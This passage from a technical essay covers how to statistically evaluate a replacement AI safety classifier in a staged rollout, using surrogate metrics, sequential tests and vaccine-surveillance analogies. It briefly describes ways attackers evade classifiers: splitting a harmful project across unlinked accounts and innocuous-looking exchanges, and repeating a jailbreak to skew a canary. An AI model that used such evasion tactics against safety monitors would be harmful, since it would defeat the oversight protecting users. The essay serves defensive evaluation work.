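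If the team can run the new classifier only in the canary, it can still reduce some of the noise. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for trials in which the trigger, here a disagreement between the classifiers, is visible only in the treatment group. The team would reweight control accounts to resemble the canary accounts that had no disagreement. Any remaining difference between those two sets should be due to chance, so the team can subtract it from the overall result. In one real experiment, the method reduced the variance by a factor of 60. The result depends on the reweighting, so running both classifiers in both groups is safer if the team can do it.

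*Network experimentation at scale (2020)* states two further conditions. Whether a user triggers must not depend on which group that user or anyone else is in, and the treatment must not affect users who don't trigger. A safety classifier can easily break the first condition. People in the control group who retry after being blocked may create more exchanges on which the classifiers disagree, so the control group would have more triggered exchanges, many from its most persistent users.

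Starting from each account's first disagreement avoids this. Until then, both classifiers have made the same decisions, so the groups should reach that point at the same rate. The team counts everything the account does afterwards, including on days without another disagreement. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments (2018)* found that effects can differ between days when users trigger and other days, so counting only days with a disagreement could misstate the effect on abandonment.

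As in a shadow run, a block can cut an answer short before the other classifier would have flagged it. If the old classifier flags an answer after 50 words and the new one would flag it after 200, the control group's log shows a disagreement because the answer is blocked before the new classifier can flag it. The canary's log shows that both flagged it. The team can treat the groups alike by recording a trigger whenever one classifier flags an answer before the other, whether or not the other flags it later.

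Two checks can reveal violations. The number of triggered accounts in each group should match the planned split, and the untriggered exchanges should show no effect. Deng and Hu ran the second check on three Bing experiments and found no significant effects (p = 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55).

They also compared a narrower analysis, which keeps only sessions containing a trigger, with a broader one, which keeps everything after a user's first trigger. In an experiment that reached 5% of users and 1% of sessions, the narrower analysis left 1.75% of the original variance and the broader one left 4.4%. The narrower analysis works for measuring an immediate reaction, such as a retry, but it can't show whether a blocked user comes back the next day.

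Triggering reduces noise much less when the harm is rare. The noise in a count of misses comes from the misses, not from the millions of harmless exchanges. Restricting the analysis to exchanges where the classifiers disagree removes only the five misses a day that they share, out of the old classifier's 20, so the team still has to wait for enough harmful exchanges.

### Substitute measures

A team can avoid that wait by measuring a surrogate, or proxy, which is something more common that it expects to rise and fall with real harm. A safety team has three obvious candidates.

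| Substitute | What it measures | How a new classifier can break the link with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Exchanges that score just below the threshold | It may score borderline harmless exchanges differently |
| Graded severity | Labellers' grades for the answers that users receive, from borderline to severe | It may block more mild cases without stopping severe ones |
| Average risk score | The mean score of everything that gets through | Small changes in millions of harmless scores can outweigh every miss |

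A small drift in the scores of harmless exchanges can hide a reduction in misses when the comparison uses average scores. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.001, they add up to 10,000 a day on the example service. The old classifier's 20 misses contribute at most 20 of that, so a 0.2% drift in the scores of harmless exchanges would change the average as much as eliminating every miss.

A substitute is valid if, among cases with the same value of the substitute, the chance of harm is the same under either classifier. Any effect of the classifier on harm then comes through its effect on the substitute. The team can estimate the chance of harm at each value of the substitute and compare the average estimate in the two groups. The estimate varies less than harm itself because it leaves out the randomness in whether each case turns out harmful.

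Suppose the old classifier has 100,000 near misses a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the new one has 50,000. If the share of harmful near misses stayed at one in 10,000, the new classifier would have only five harmful ones. But the new classifier might have fewer near misses only because it gives lower scores to harmless chemistry homework. All 10 harmful exchanges would remain, so the drop in near misses would not show that the new classifier is safer.

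The team can prevent this error by using the same third model, one that neither classifier's developers used in training, to grade the answers that get through in both groups. The substitute measure is then most likely to track real harm when both have the same cause. If the new classifier detects a disguise that attackers use to get both partial and complete instructions, it will reduce borderline and severe answers together. But if it detects only clumsy attempts, borderline answers will fall while skilled attackers still get complete instructions.

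Airbnb had a similar problem with the number of people who viewed listings for specific dates. That number usually rises with bookings, but a better search page can increase bookings while reducing views, because people find a place sooner. Deng, Du and colleagues at Airbnb instead trained a model that used a user's engagement with each listing to estimate how likely they were to book it. The resulting measure had 57% less variance than bookings.

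### Checking a substitute on past changes

Deng, Du and colleagues then compared the substitutes with actual bookings in past experiments. Of 141 experiments, they kept the 32 with at least 4 million users and a significant effect on bookings. The older substitute moved in the wrong direction in five of the 32 and had a correlation of 0.64 with the effect on bookings. The new one moved in the right direction in all 32 and had a correlation of 0.96. This is strong evidence that the new substitute works in experiments that change bookings, but it doesn't show how often the substitute moves when bookings don't.

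High overall agreement can be misleading when positives are rare, just as a classifier's accuracy can. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The conclusions agreed for about 95% of 1,098 test arms (the versions that Netflix tried). But about a fifth of the arms that looked worth launching from the early data had no significant benefit at 63 days, and the predictions missed about a third of the arms that did.

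The best substitute also depends on the size of the trial. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a substitute's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome:

quality = correlation of true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of true effects)

The noise variance measures the error in one trial, and the variance of true effects measures how much the substitute really moves from one change to another. Suppose expert severity grades have a true correlation of 0.9 with harm, but their noise variance equals the variance of their true effects. Their quality is 0.9 ÷ √2 = 0.64. An automated score with a true correlation of 0.7 and a noise variance one tenth of the variance of its true effects has a quality of 0.67, so it is slightly better. With ten times as much data, the quality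 of the expert grades rises to 0.86 and that of the automated score to 0.70, so the expert grades are clearly better.

Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated these quantities from 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. A safety team might have only five past classifier changes. A substitute that got the direction right in all five would be better than guessing, but it might be no more reliable than Airbnb's older substitute, which was right in 27 of 32 experiments and would have a 43% chance of getting all five right.

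The team can create more comparisons by running retired classifiers over stored traffic. For each pair of classifiers, it labels the traffic on which they disagree to find which one catches more harm, then checks whether the substitute metric favors the same classifier. Six versions give 15 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they provide less evidence than 15 separate changes. The team should also check each kind of harm separately, since a substitute can work for fraud and fail for weapons. *PROXIMA (2026)* proposes a method for finding the segments in which an existing substitute fails.

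A substitute metric with a good record may still fail on the next change. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the new experiment resembles past ones, which is reasonable for a retrained classifier but less so when a team replaces a text classifier with a probe of the main model's activations. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), by industry experimenters, warns that simple substitutes, which use early readings of the outcome itself, may perform poorly when the outcome is an infrequent, one-time event or when the product changes radically. Severe misuse is infrequent, and a replacement classifier may be a radical change. A decline in the substitute metric is therefore a good reason to investigate, but an improvement shouldn't count as passing the recall guardrail.

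## Checking results as they arrive

Under the decision rule for the example service, the team reads its results on a fixed date. During the canary, though, the team will want to know straight away if the new classifier is letting through more harm. An ordinary statistical test gives too many false alarms if the team reruns it each time new data arrive.

### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

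An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once. If the team runs it every day and stops at the first significant result, every look gives chance another opportunity to produce one. For two equally good classifiers and evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly:

| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 22% | 32% |

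A team that checks a two-week canary every day therefore has about a 22% chance of a false alarm. The chance would be 51% if the 14 tests were independent, but each day's data include all the earlier days' data, so the results are similar from one day to the next.

*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reports that continuous checking can more than double the false alarm probability within 10,000 observations. If the experiment has no time limit, the probability reaches 100%, because a chance difference will eventually cross the significance threshold. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effects and tested the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test's false alarm rate rose far above 5%, while the rate for a test designed for continuous checking stayed below 5%.

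### Planned interim looks

A group sequential design sets a maximum sample size and divides the 5% false alarm probability among several looks. Two classic versions divide it very differently. With four evenly spaced looks, the result is significant if its p-value is below these limits:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
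| 4 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Extra data needed for 80% power | 20% | 2% |

The O'Brien-Fleming limits add almost nothing to the sample size a trial needs, but they allow an early stop only for a very large effect. Pocock's limits make an early stop much easier, so the team has to plan for a larger trial. The planned size is a maximum, and a trial that stops early uses less data.

The team doesn't have to fix the dates of its checks in advance if it uses an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% the team may have used by the time it has collected a given share of the data. If the team skips a check, it can use that part of the 5% later.

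A group sequential design needs a good estimate of the maximum sample size. In simulations for Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, the false alarm rate rose to 7% or 8% when a trial ran well past its planned size. The calculations also become impractical beyond a few hundred checks of the data. Group sequential designs therefore suit common measures such as retries, which a team can check once a day in a trial of known length.

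### Always-valid results

An always-valid p-value stays reliable no matter when the team stops the test. If the classifiers are equally good, the chance that it will ever fall below 0.05 is at most 5%. The matching 95% interval, called a confidence sequence, has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at all looks together. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance only at a single look chosen in advance.

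Companies already use these methods at scale. In 2015, a commercial A/B testing platform with thousands of clients began using Johari and colleagues' method. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe a similar service at Adobe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, and they checked it on thousands of real experiments.

Allowing for repeated checks reduces a test's power. Spotify simulated trials with 500 users in each group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The simulation included the Bonferroni correction, with each look at the results counted as one test. A single ordinary test at the end would have had about 94% power.

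| Method | 14 looks | 56 looks | 500 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential | 90% | 89% | Not practical |
| Always-valid | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Bonferroni correction | 75% | 62% | 40% |

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that 90% power would take about 430 users per group with a single look, 500 with the group sequential test and 700 with the always-valid test. The simple Bonferroni correction beat the always-valid test at 14 looks, so a team that checks daily for two weeks gains little from a method that allows unlimited checking.

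Spotify's simulation used normally distributed data with a known maximum sample size. But confirmed misses are rare, arrive one at a time, and may take an unpredictable time to accumulate, so an always-valid test suits them better.

### A betting test for rare harms

Suppose the team splits traffic 50/50 between the old and new classifiers and records each miss that reviewers confirm. If the classifiers are equally good, each confirmed miss is equally likely to come from either one.

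The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that 75% of the misses will come from the new classifier's group, as they would if the new classifier let through three times as much harm. After each miss, it multiplies the stake by the probability under the bet divided by the probability under a fair coin:

miss in the new group: 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5

miss in the old group: 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5

If the first six misses come from the new, new, old, new, new and new groups, the stake goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53 and 3.80. The team raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20. This happens if the first eight misses all come from the new group, because 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

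The false alarm probability stays below 5% because the game is fair when the classifiers are equally good. On average, each miss leaves the stake unchanged:

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

No rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable, so the average stake at the end is no more than 1. The stake can't go below zero, so if it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above 20 × 5% = 1, which is impossible. The team can therefore check after every miss, and stop whenever it likes or extend the trial. The actual false alarm probability is about 4%, because the stake usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. If the new classifier is better than the old one, the probability is even lower.

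If the new classifier really does let through three times as much harm, the stake's logarithm grows by an average of

0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.131

per miss, so the alarm takes about ln 20 ÷ 0.131 ≈ 23 misses. The true average is slightly higher, again because the stake jumps past 20. The number varies a lot from one trial to the next. About half of trials would raise the alarm within 19 misses and 80% within 32. An ordinary one-sided test needs 23 misses for 80% power, but the team can run it only once.

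The same method works for a 10% canary with different factors. If the classifiers are equally good, 10% of misses come from the canary. If the new one lets through three times as much, the canary's share is

(0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 25%

| | 50/50 split | 10% canary |
|---|---|---|
| New group's share of misses if the classifiers are equal | 50% | 10% |
| New group's share if its rate is triple | 75% | 25% |
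| Factor for a miss in the new group | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Factor for a miss in the old group | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Fewest misses that can raise the alarm | 8 | 4 |
| Approximate average if the rate is triple | 23 | 32 |

How long this takes depends on how many misses the team can find. Suppose the new classifier would raise misses on the example service from 20 a day to 60 if it handled all traffic, and the team confirms one miss in ten through outside reports, which don't depend on either classifier. A 50/50 trial would produce four confirmed misses a day and trigger the alarm after about six days. A 10% canary would produce 2.4 a day and take about 13 days. The canary is slower but would cause about 53 extra misses before the alarm, compared with about 115 in the 50/50 trial.

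### Adding a lower limit

The betting test is a one-sided version of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The SPRT adds a lower limit, at which the team stops and concludes that the rate has not tripled. For a 5% false alarm probability and 80% power, the limits are approximately

upper: 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16

lower: 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21

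With a 50/50 split, the SPRT would need an average of about 15 misses if the rate had tripled and about 9 if it hadn't changed, compared with 23 for the ordinary test. Reaching the lower limit doesn't show that the new classifier is safe, because a classifier that let through one and a half times as much harm would often reach it too. A team watching for harm should usually leave out the lower limit and keep counting until the trial ends.

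### When the bet is wrong

*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) warns that an SPRT can detect a problem late, or miss it, if researchers choose the wrong relative risk in advance. The bet on 75% has the same weakness. Over a long run of misses, the stake tends to grow only if the new group's true share is above 63%, meaning a miss rate about 1.7 times the old one. If the new classifier lets through 1.5 times as much harm as the old one, the stake tends to shrink and the alarm may never go off.

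The team can hedge by splitting the stake, for example by putting half on a share of 75% and half on a share of 60%. The combined bet is still fair, so the alarm threshold stays at 20.

| True rate in the new group | Average misses, all on 75% | Average misses, divided stake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times the old rate | 23 | At most about 28 |
| 2 times | 76 | At most about 78 |
| 1.5 times | May never raise the alarm | At most about 183 |

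Johari and colleagues use a mixture sequential probability ratio test (mixture SPRT), which averages the likelihood ratio over a continuous distribution of possible effects. The length of the test doesn't depend much on the variance chosen for that distribution. In their simulations, setting the variance wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and setting it wrong by a factor of 1,000 doubled the average length.

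*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) applies the idea to counts. If the team spreads its stake evenly over every share from 0% to 100%, eight misses in a row from the new group raise the stake to about 28, still enough for an alarm. But if 17 of 23 misses come from the new group, the even spread reaches only about 3.5, compared with 15.4 for the bet on 75%. Unlike the bet on 75%, though, the even spread can also detect that the new classifier is better.

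The team can also use the stake to compute an always-valid p-value, which is 1 divided by the highest stake so far. The confidence sequence contains every share that the team couldn't reject if it tested that share instead of the fair coin's 50%. After 17 misses in the new group and 6 in the old one, an ordinary 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.1 to 8.8, while the confidence sequence from the even spread runs from about 0.8 to 15. A team that checked after every miss and relied on the ordinary interval would wrongly think it had ruled out equal rates.

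### Failure counts at Netflix

Lindon and Malek developed their method for situations like software canaries, in which traffic varies by the hour and a fault can affect many people quickly. In one of their examples, a streaming company compared how often videos started successfully under its existing software and under a new version. The new version had a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The test took less than a second to detect the drop in successful starts, and the company stopped the canary before the bug reached everyone.

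The speed came from the number of events. A large streaming service records successful starts constantly, while the example service might confirm two to four misses a day. The same method that took less than a second to reach a result for video starts would take days or weeks for a safety classifier.

In another example, the company compared two versions of its sign-up process and could have chosen a winner after about one week instead of the planned nine. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* (Lindon and Kallus) extends this work to complaints and crashes, with confidence sequences for each group's cumulative rate and for the difference between groups.

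### MaxSPRT in vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers face a problem closer to a safety team's, because serious side effects are rare and they want to find them soon after a vaccine comes into use. Since the mid-2000s, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several healthcare organisations, has checked new vaccines using weekly data.

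Its main method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and colleagues described in full in 2011. Researchers don't have to guess the relative risk in advance, because the test uses whichever increased risk best fits the data so far. If researchers expected μ events and have seen c, with c greater than μ, they calculate

log likelihood ratio = μ − c + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

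They raise the alarm when this reaches a critical value. Choosing the best bet after seeing the data isn't a fair game, so the critical value has to be higher than the betting test's ln 20 ≈ 3.0. It also depends on how long the researchers plan to watch. For monitoring that ends once they would have expected 20 events, the critical value is 3.63. If they had expected three events by now, nine would be enough for an alarm and eight would not:

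3 − 9 + 9 × ln(9 ÷ 3) ≈ 3.9

3 − 8 + 8 × ln(8 ÷ 3) ≈ 2.8

With this version, a single event can raise the alarm if it comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, show that requiring at least three events improves the test, because it allows a lower critical value later on. When the true risk was twice the baseline and monitoring ended at 20 expected events, the requirement raised power from 92.1% to 93.6% and reduced the average time to an alarm from 6.96 expected events to 6.62. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six events. A free software package by Silva and Kulldorff (2026) calculates exact critical values, including for comparisons between two groups.

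MaxSPRT detected a real problem with the MMRV vaccine, which combines the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with the chickenpox vaccine. From 2007, researchers compared the weekly total of seizures after MMRV with the number expected from past MMR vaccinations. They set the critical value to keep the false alarm probability below 5% over several years of weekly checks. According to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, the alarm came after about 43,000 doses. Children who received MMRV were about twice as likely to have a fever-related seizure 7 to 10 days later as children who received the two vaccines separately. The researchers reported the problem to the US vaccine advisory committee in February 2008, and the committee withdrew its preference for MMRV.

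A few cases can be enough to raise an alarm. Researchers monitoring a rotavirus vaccine found six cases of a serious bowel obstruction after about 208,000 doses, a significant increase at 8.4 times the expected rate (Contemporary Pediatrics' *monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk*).

### Stopping quickly for harm and slowly for success

A team should use different stopping rules for bad news and good news. Kulldorff and Silva explain that researchers running a clinical trial care about its final size because recruiting patients is expensive. Once a vaccine is in general use, by contrast, collecting more data is cheap, and every week of delay in finding a problem exposes more people to it.

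A canary limits exposure, as a clinical trial does, but it is easy to stop because the old classifier is ready to take over. On the example service, a false alarm that delayed a good classifier for a week would still allow about 70 misses that the classifier could have prevented. Releasing a classifier that tripled the number of misses would add 40 a day until someone noticed. The team might therefore accept more false alarms in exchange for a faster warning. Raising the alarm at a stake of 10 instead of 20 would increase the limit on the false alarm probability from 5% to 10% and reduce the average number of misses needed from 23 to about 18.

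There is much less reason to rush to declare a success. The first few days don't cover a full week of traffic, and attackers may need time to find the new classifier's weaknesses. Spotify's *Lesson 2* describes a similar approach. The company's platform tests continuously for deterioration, but Spotify advises its experimenters to judge success only at the end of an experiment, which maximises statistical power and allows for effects that change over time.

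Stopping early for harm can only prevent a release, so it can't increase the chance of releasing a classifier that is no better. The final test of success can therefore still use the full 5% level. The harm rule slightly reduces power, because it will occasionally stop the trial of a good classifier.

The betting test is for harms that the team could tolerate in small numbers. The severity limit in the rollback plan applies to severe harms, whatever the stake in the test.

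### Labels that arrive late

A confirmed miss may enter the count days or weeks after the exchange. This doesn't bias the comparison if the delay is the same in both groups. But if reviewers read the canary's cases first and leave a backlog from the control group, the first eight confirmed misses could all come from the canary, which would set off the alarm even if the classifiers were equally good.

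The team can avoid this by putting both groups' cases in one queue, hiding which group each came from and reading them in random order. It can also wait until nearly all of a day's labels are ready. Gandhi and colleagues report that vaccine researchers commonly wait until their data are at least 90% complete, which has meant a 12-week delay in some studies. That was too slow for COVID-19 vaccines, so researchers used past delays to estimate how many cases were still missing.

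Labels can also change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume the data behind earlier tests stay the same. If an expert overturns a label after the team has updated the stake, the alarm may already have sounded for a miss that never happened. For a routine alarm, the team should update the stake only after an expert has confirmed the label.

Measures that keep accumulating for each user cause a related problem. An account's total number of retries grows throughout the trial, so its value can change between looks. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* uses a small simulation to show that standard sequential tests can give too many false alarms with such measures. One way to avoid this is to count only the retries in each account's first week and include the account only after that week ends,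 so that its value is final.

### Traffic that changes during the trial

Harmful traffic can double overnight when a new jailbreak spreads. This doesn't invalidate the betting test if both groups face the same increase, because the test uses only the group in which each miss occurs. Lindon and Malek give an example from Wald, in which two guns fire at a target at the same time. Gusts of wind change how often the guns hit, but they affect both equally, so the comparison remains fair.

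A comparison with past rates doesn't have this protection. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's researchers first tested their approach, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, though earlier studies had suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizure rates, probably because the participating organisations had improved their data collection. A safety team could make the same mistake if it got better at detecting misses during the canary and then compared the new classifier with last month's figures.

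The team has to change the factors when it changes the traffic split. It uses 2.5 and 0.83 for exchanges that took place while the canary had 10% of traffic. After the canary's share rises to 50%, the team uses 1.5 and 0.5 for new exchanges and carries the stake over. If it used the 10% factors on a 50/50 split, the stake would grow by an average of 67% per miss even if the classifiers were equally good.

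Near-identical attacks are more dangerous because one attacker in the canary could raise the alarm alone by sending the same successful jailbreak eight times, or only four times in a 10% canary. The team should count each attacker, or each group of linked accounts, only once.

Sequential methods don't correct for bias in the comparison itself. If attackers move from the canary to the control group, the two groups are no longer comparable, however carefully the results are checked. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* treats bias as a separate problem that needs its own correction.

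### Why early alarms exaggerate

A trial that stops as soon as the results look bad tends to stop when chance has made them look worse than they are. In the 50/50 betting test, an alarm within the first 21 misses requires at least 3.2 times as many misses in the new group as in the old one. A new classifier whose true miss rate is double the old one's could still trigger such an alarm, and its measured miss rate would then be at least 3.2 times the old one's.

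The alarm is good evidence that the new classifier is worse, but the ratio at that moment is a poor estimate of how much worse. The team should report the confidence sequence with that ratio, then use fresh data to estimate the size of the problem. After a rollback, the team can collect this data by running the new classifier on later traffic without acting on its outputs.

Vaccine researchers also check their alarms against more data. After the MMRV alarm, the CDC first reported nine fever-related seizures per 10,000 children given MMRV and four per 10,000 given separate vaccines, an adjusted odds ratio of 2.3. Once the data included about twice as many MMRV doses, the estimated relative risk was 1.98, with 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses. The estimate shrank slightly, as one would expect, but the additional data confirmed the increased risk.

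Other early signals fade as monitoring continues. Gandhi and colleagues describe one such signal, a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after the shingles vaccine Shingrix. They note that people who get a new vaccine first are often at higher risk than those who get it later, so early results can mislead for reasons other than chance.

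## What a staged rollout cannot show about rare harms

A betting test can't raise an alarm until reviewers have confirmed several misses. The most serious harms may be so rare that the canary ends before one occurs, and the team then has to decide how much to infer from a log that contains no such harms.

Suppose one of the old classifier's 20 daily misses on the example service is serious, or one in every 10 million exchanges. A 1% canary handles 1.4 million exchanges in two weeks. If the new classifier has the same rate of serious misses, the canary has an 87% chance of containing none, even if reviewers would recognise every one. If the rate were three times as high, the chance would still be 66%.

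### The rule of three

If each exchange has a small, independent chance p of being a serious miss, the chance of seeing none in n exchanges is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The rule of three comes from working backwards to the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule in a medical journal in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it when reading reports of operations on more than 30 patients with no complications.

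If a canary of 1.4 million exchanges shows no serious misses, the upper limit on the new classifier's rate of serious misses is about one in 470,000, which is 21 times the old classifier's rate. The canary therefore can't rule out that the new classifier would have 20 serious misses a day instead of one.

| Canary | Exchanges | Chance of no serious misses if the rate is 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | A clean result rules out rates above |
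|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 2 weeks | 1.4 million | 25% | 87% | 99% | 1 in 470,000 |
| 1% for 12 weeks | 8.4 million | 0.02% | 43% | 92% | 1 in 2.8 million |
| 10% for 2 weeks | 14 million | Under 0.01% | 25% | 87% | 1 in 4.7 million |
| 50% for 2 weeks | 70 million | Under 0.01% | 0.09% | 50% | 1 in 23 million |

Ruling out a harm rate of one in 10 million takes 30 million exchanges without that harm. A 1% canary would need 300 days to reach that number, a 10% canary 30 days, and a 50% canary six days. To rule out a rate of one in a billion, the whole service would have to run for 300 days without the harm occurring. OpenAI's floor of one in 200,000 messages for Deployment Simulation is the same kind of limit for a smaller sample.

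These figures assume that reviewers find every serious miss. If they find only one in ten, a two-week canary on 1% of traffic in which they find no serious misses rules out only rates above about one in 47,000.

Comparison with the control group can make a canary with no serious misses look better than it is. Over the same two weeks, the other 99% of traffic would contain about 14 serious misses, but a new classifier that was only as good as the old one would still have an 87% chance of having none in its 1%.

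### What to conclude from zero events

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the rate. If the team put one in 470,000 into its forecast for full release, it would predict 21 serious misses a day and reject the new classifier, and on the same evidence it would have to reject the old one too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions. It recommends stating a prior belief about the rate and updating it with the data.

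For example, the team might believe from earlier evidence that the rate is about one in 10 million, and give that belief the same weight as one event seen in 10 million exchanges. A standard calculation adds the 1.4 million clean exchanges and lowers the estimate to one in 11.4 million. A sceptic who starts with the equivalent of one event in a million exchanges ends at one in 2.4 million. Their estimates began a factor of 10 apart and are still nearly a factor of five apart, so the canary has done little to settle their disagreement.

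Adding up limits for different harms is also a mistake. If the team watches for ten kinds of serious harm and sees none, the ten separate limits add up to 30/n, even though seeing no harm of any kind limits the total to 3/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this accumulating pessimism as a key shortcoming of the rule, along with the difficulty of comparing a treatment that has had no events with one that has had some.

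### Harms that more traffic won't reveal

Some harm takes months to appear, or appears where the company can't see it. Suppose the delay between a harmful answer and its consequences averages six months and follows an exponential distribution. By the end of a two-week canary, only about 4% of the consequences would have appeared. Reviewers can judge the answers much sooner, but only if they find them and recognise the danger.

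Averages can also mislead when a few events cause most of the damage. If 999 of every 1,000 serious misses cause one unit of damage each and the remaining one causes 10,000, the true average is about 11 units. But a sample of 100 serious misses has about a 90% chance of leaving out the catastrophe, and the measured average would then be 1. To measure the average reliably, a trial would have to run long enough to include the kind of catastrophe the classifier is meant to prevent.

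Most attackers won't study the new classifier until full release. Even if their effort were proportional to traffic, two weeks at 1% would give the new classifier only as much hostile testing as the first 3.4 hours of full release. Over those two weeks, the canary would receive about 14 harmful exchanges, counting every kind. By comparison, the red team that attacked Cunningham and colleagues' production system made 198,000 queries. Once someone finds a weakness after full release, others can copy it, so the miss rate can jump within days.

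The first users in a trial can differ from those who come later. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes a test on the Chinese platform WeChat of a search ranking that favoured content users had viewed in the previous week. The test ran for nine days with 333,870 participants. After four days, the new ranking appeared to increase clicks, but from the fifth day the effect was no longer significant. This was probably because active users arrived first, and the ranking had more data on their recent behaviour.

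A canary with 10% of today's users is as unrepresentative of eventual users as one with 1%. Running it for longer helps, but *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) shows that this bias is usually inversely proportional to a trial's length, so doubling the length only halves the bias. Wang, Huang and Han instead give more weight to kinds of users who are less likely to have arrived yet. Across 600 WeChat experiments, their method raised the share of effective changes that experimenters correctly identified by between 28% and 37%. However, no weighting can represent users who have almost no chance of appearing during the trial, such as an attacker who opens an account months later.

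Finally, an attacker can spread a harmful project over many exchanges that each look harmless. Reviewers who label one exchange at a time will correctly mark each one as harmless, so they will count no misses however much traffic they read. Splitting the service for a staged rollout makes the project harder to see. If the attacker uses five unlinked accounts, the chance that all five land in a 1% canary is one in 10 billion, so the canary would almost certainly contain only fragments of the project, if any.

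### RotaShield and its successors

Vaccine researchers know that trials can miss rare harms that appear in general use. US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, in August 1998. In trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 controls developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the difference was not statistically significant. If the vaccine had no effect on the risk, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time.

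By June 1999, infants had received about 1.5 million doses of the RotaShield vaccine. By early July, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception. CDC would have expected 14 to 16 cases by chance in the week after a dose, so the total was not alarming in itself. But the system misses many cases, and 12 of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of vaccination. Over the previous eight years, the system had received only four such reports involving other vaccines. CDC recommended suspending use of RotaShield on 16 July, and the manufacturer recalled it in October.

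Larger studies confirmed the danger. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* reports that the risk of intussusception three to seven days after the first dose was 30 times normal in one study and 37 times normal in another. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants. At that rate, the original trials would have contained only one or two extra cases.

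Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and ran a trial on about 70,000 infants mainly to look for this one reaction. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of whom worked for Merck, explain in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* how they chose the trial's size. They expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants, so they required the trial to show only that the vaccine did not raise the risk more than tenfold. With eight cases, the trial would pass if four were in the vaccinated group but fail if five were.

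The team also checked the results throughout the trial and would stop it if the vaccine group had significantly more cases. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have triggered this rule 85% to 91% of the time, and a harmless vaccine would have triggered it 6% of the time. RotaTeq passed, but Heyse and colleagues stress that no single study can prove the absence of risk.

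General use later revealed a smaller risk. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* explains that the trials of RotaTeq and a rival vaccine, Rotarix, were too small to detect a risk below ten extra cases per 100,000 children. Studies in several countries then found one to six extra cases per 100,000. CDC estimates that this amounts to 40 to 120 infants a year in the United States. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because the benefits were much larger.

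### Attackers adapt, side effects don't

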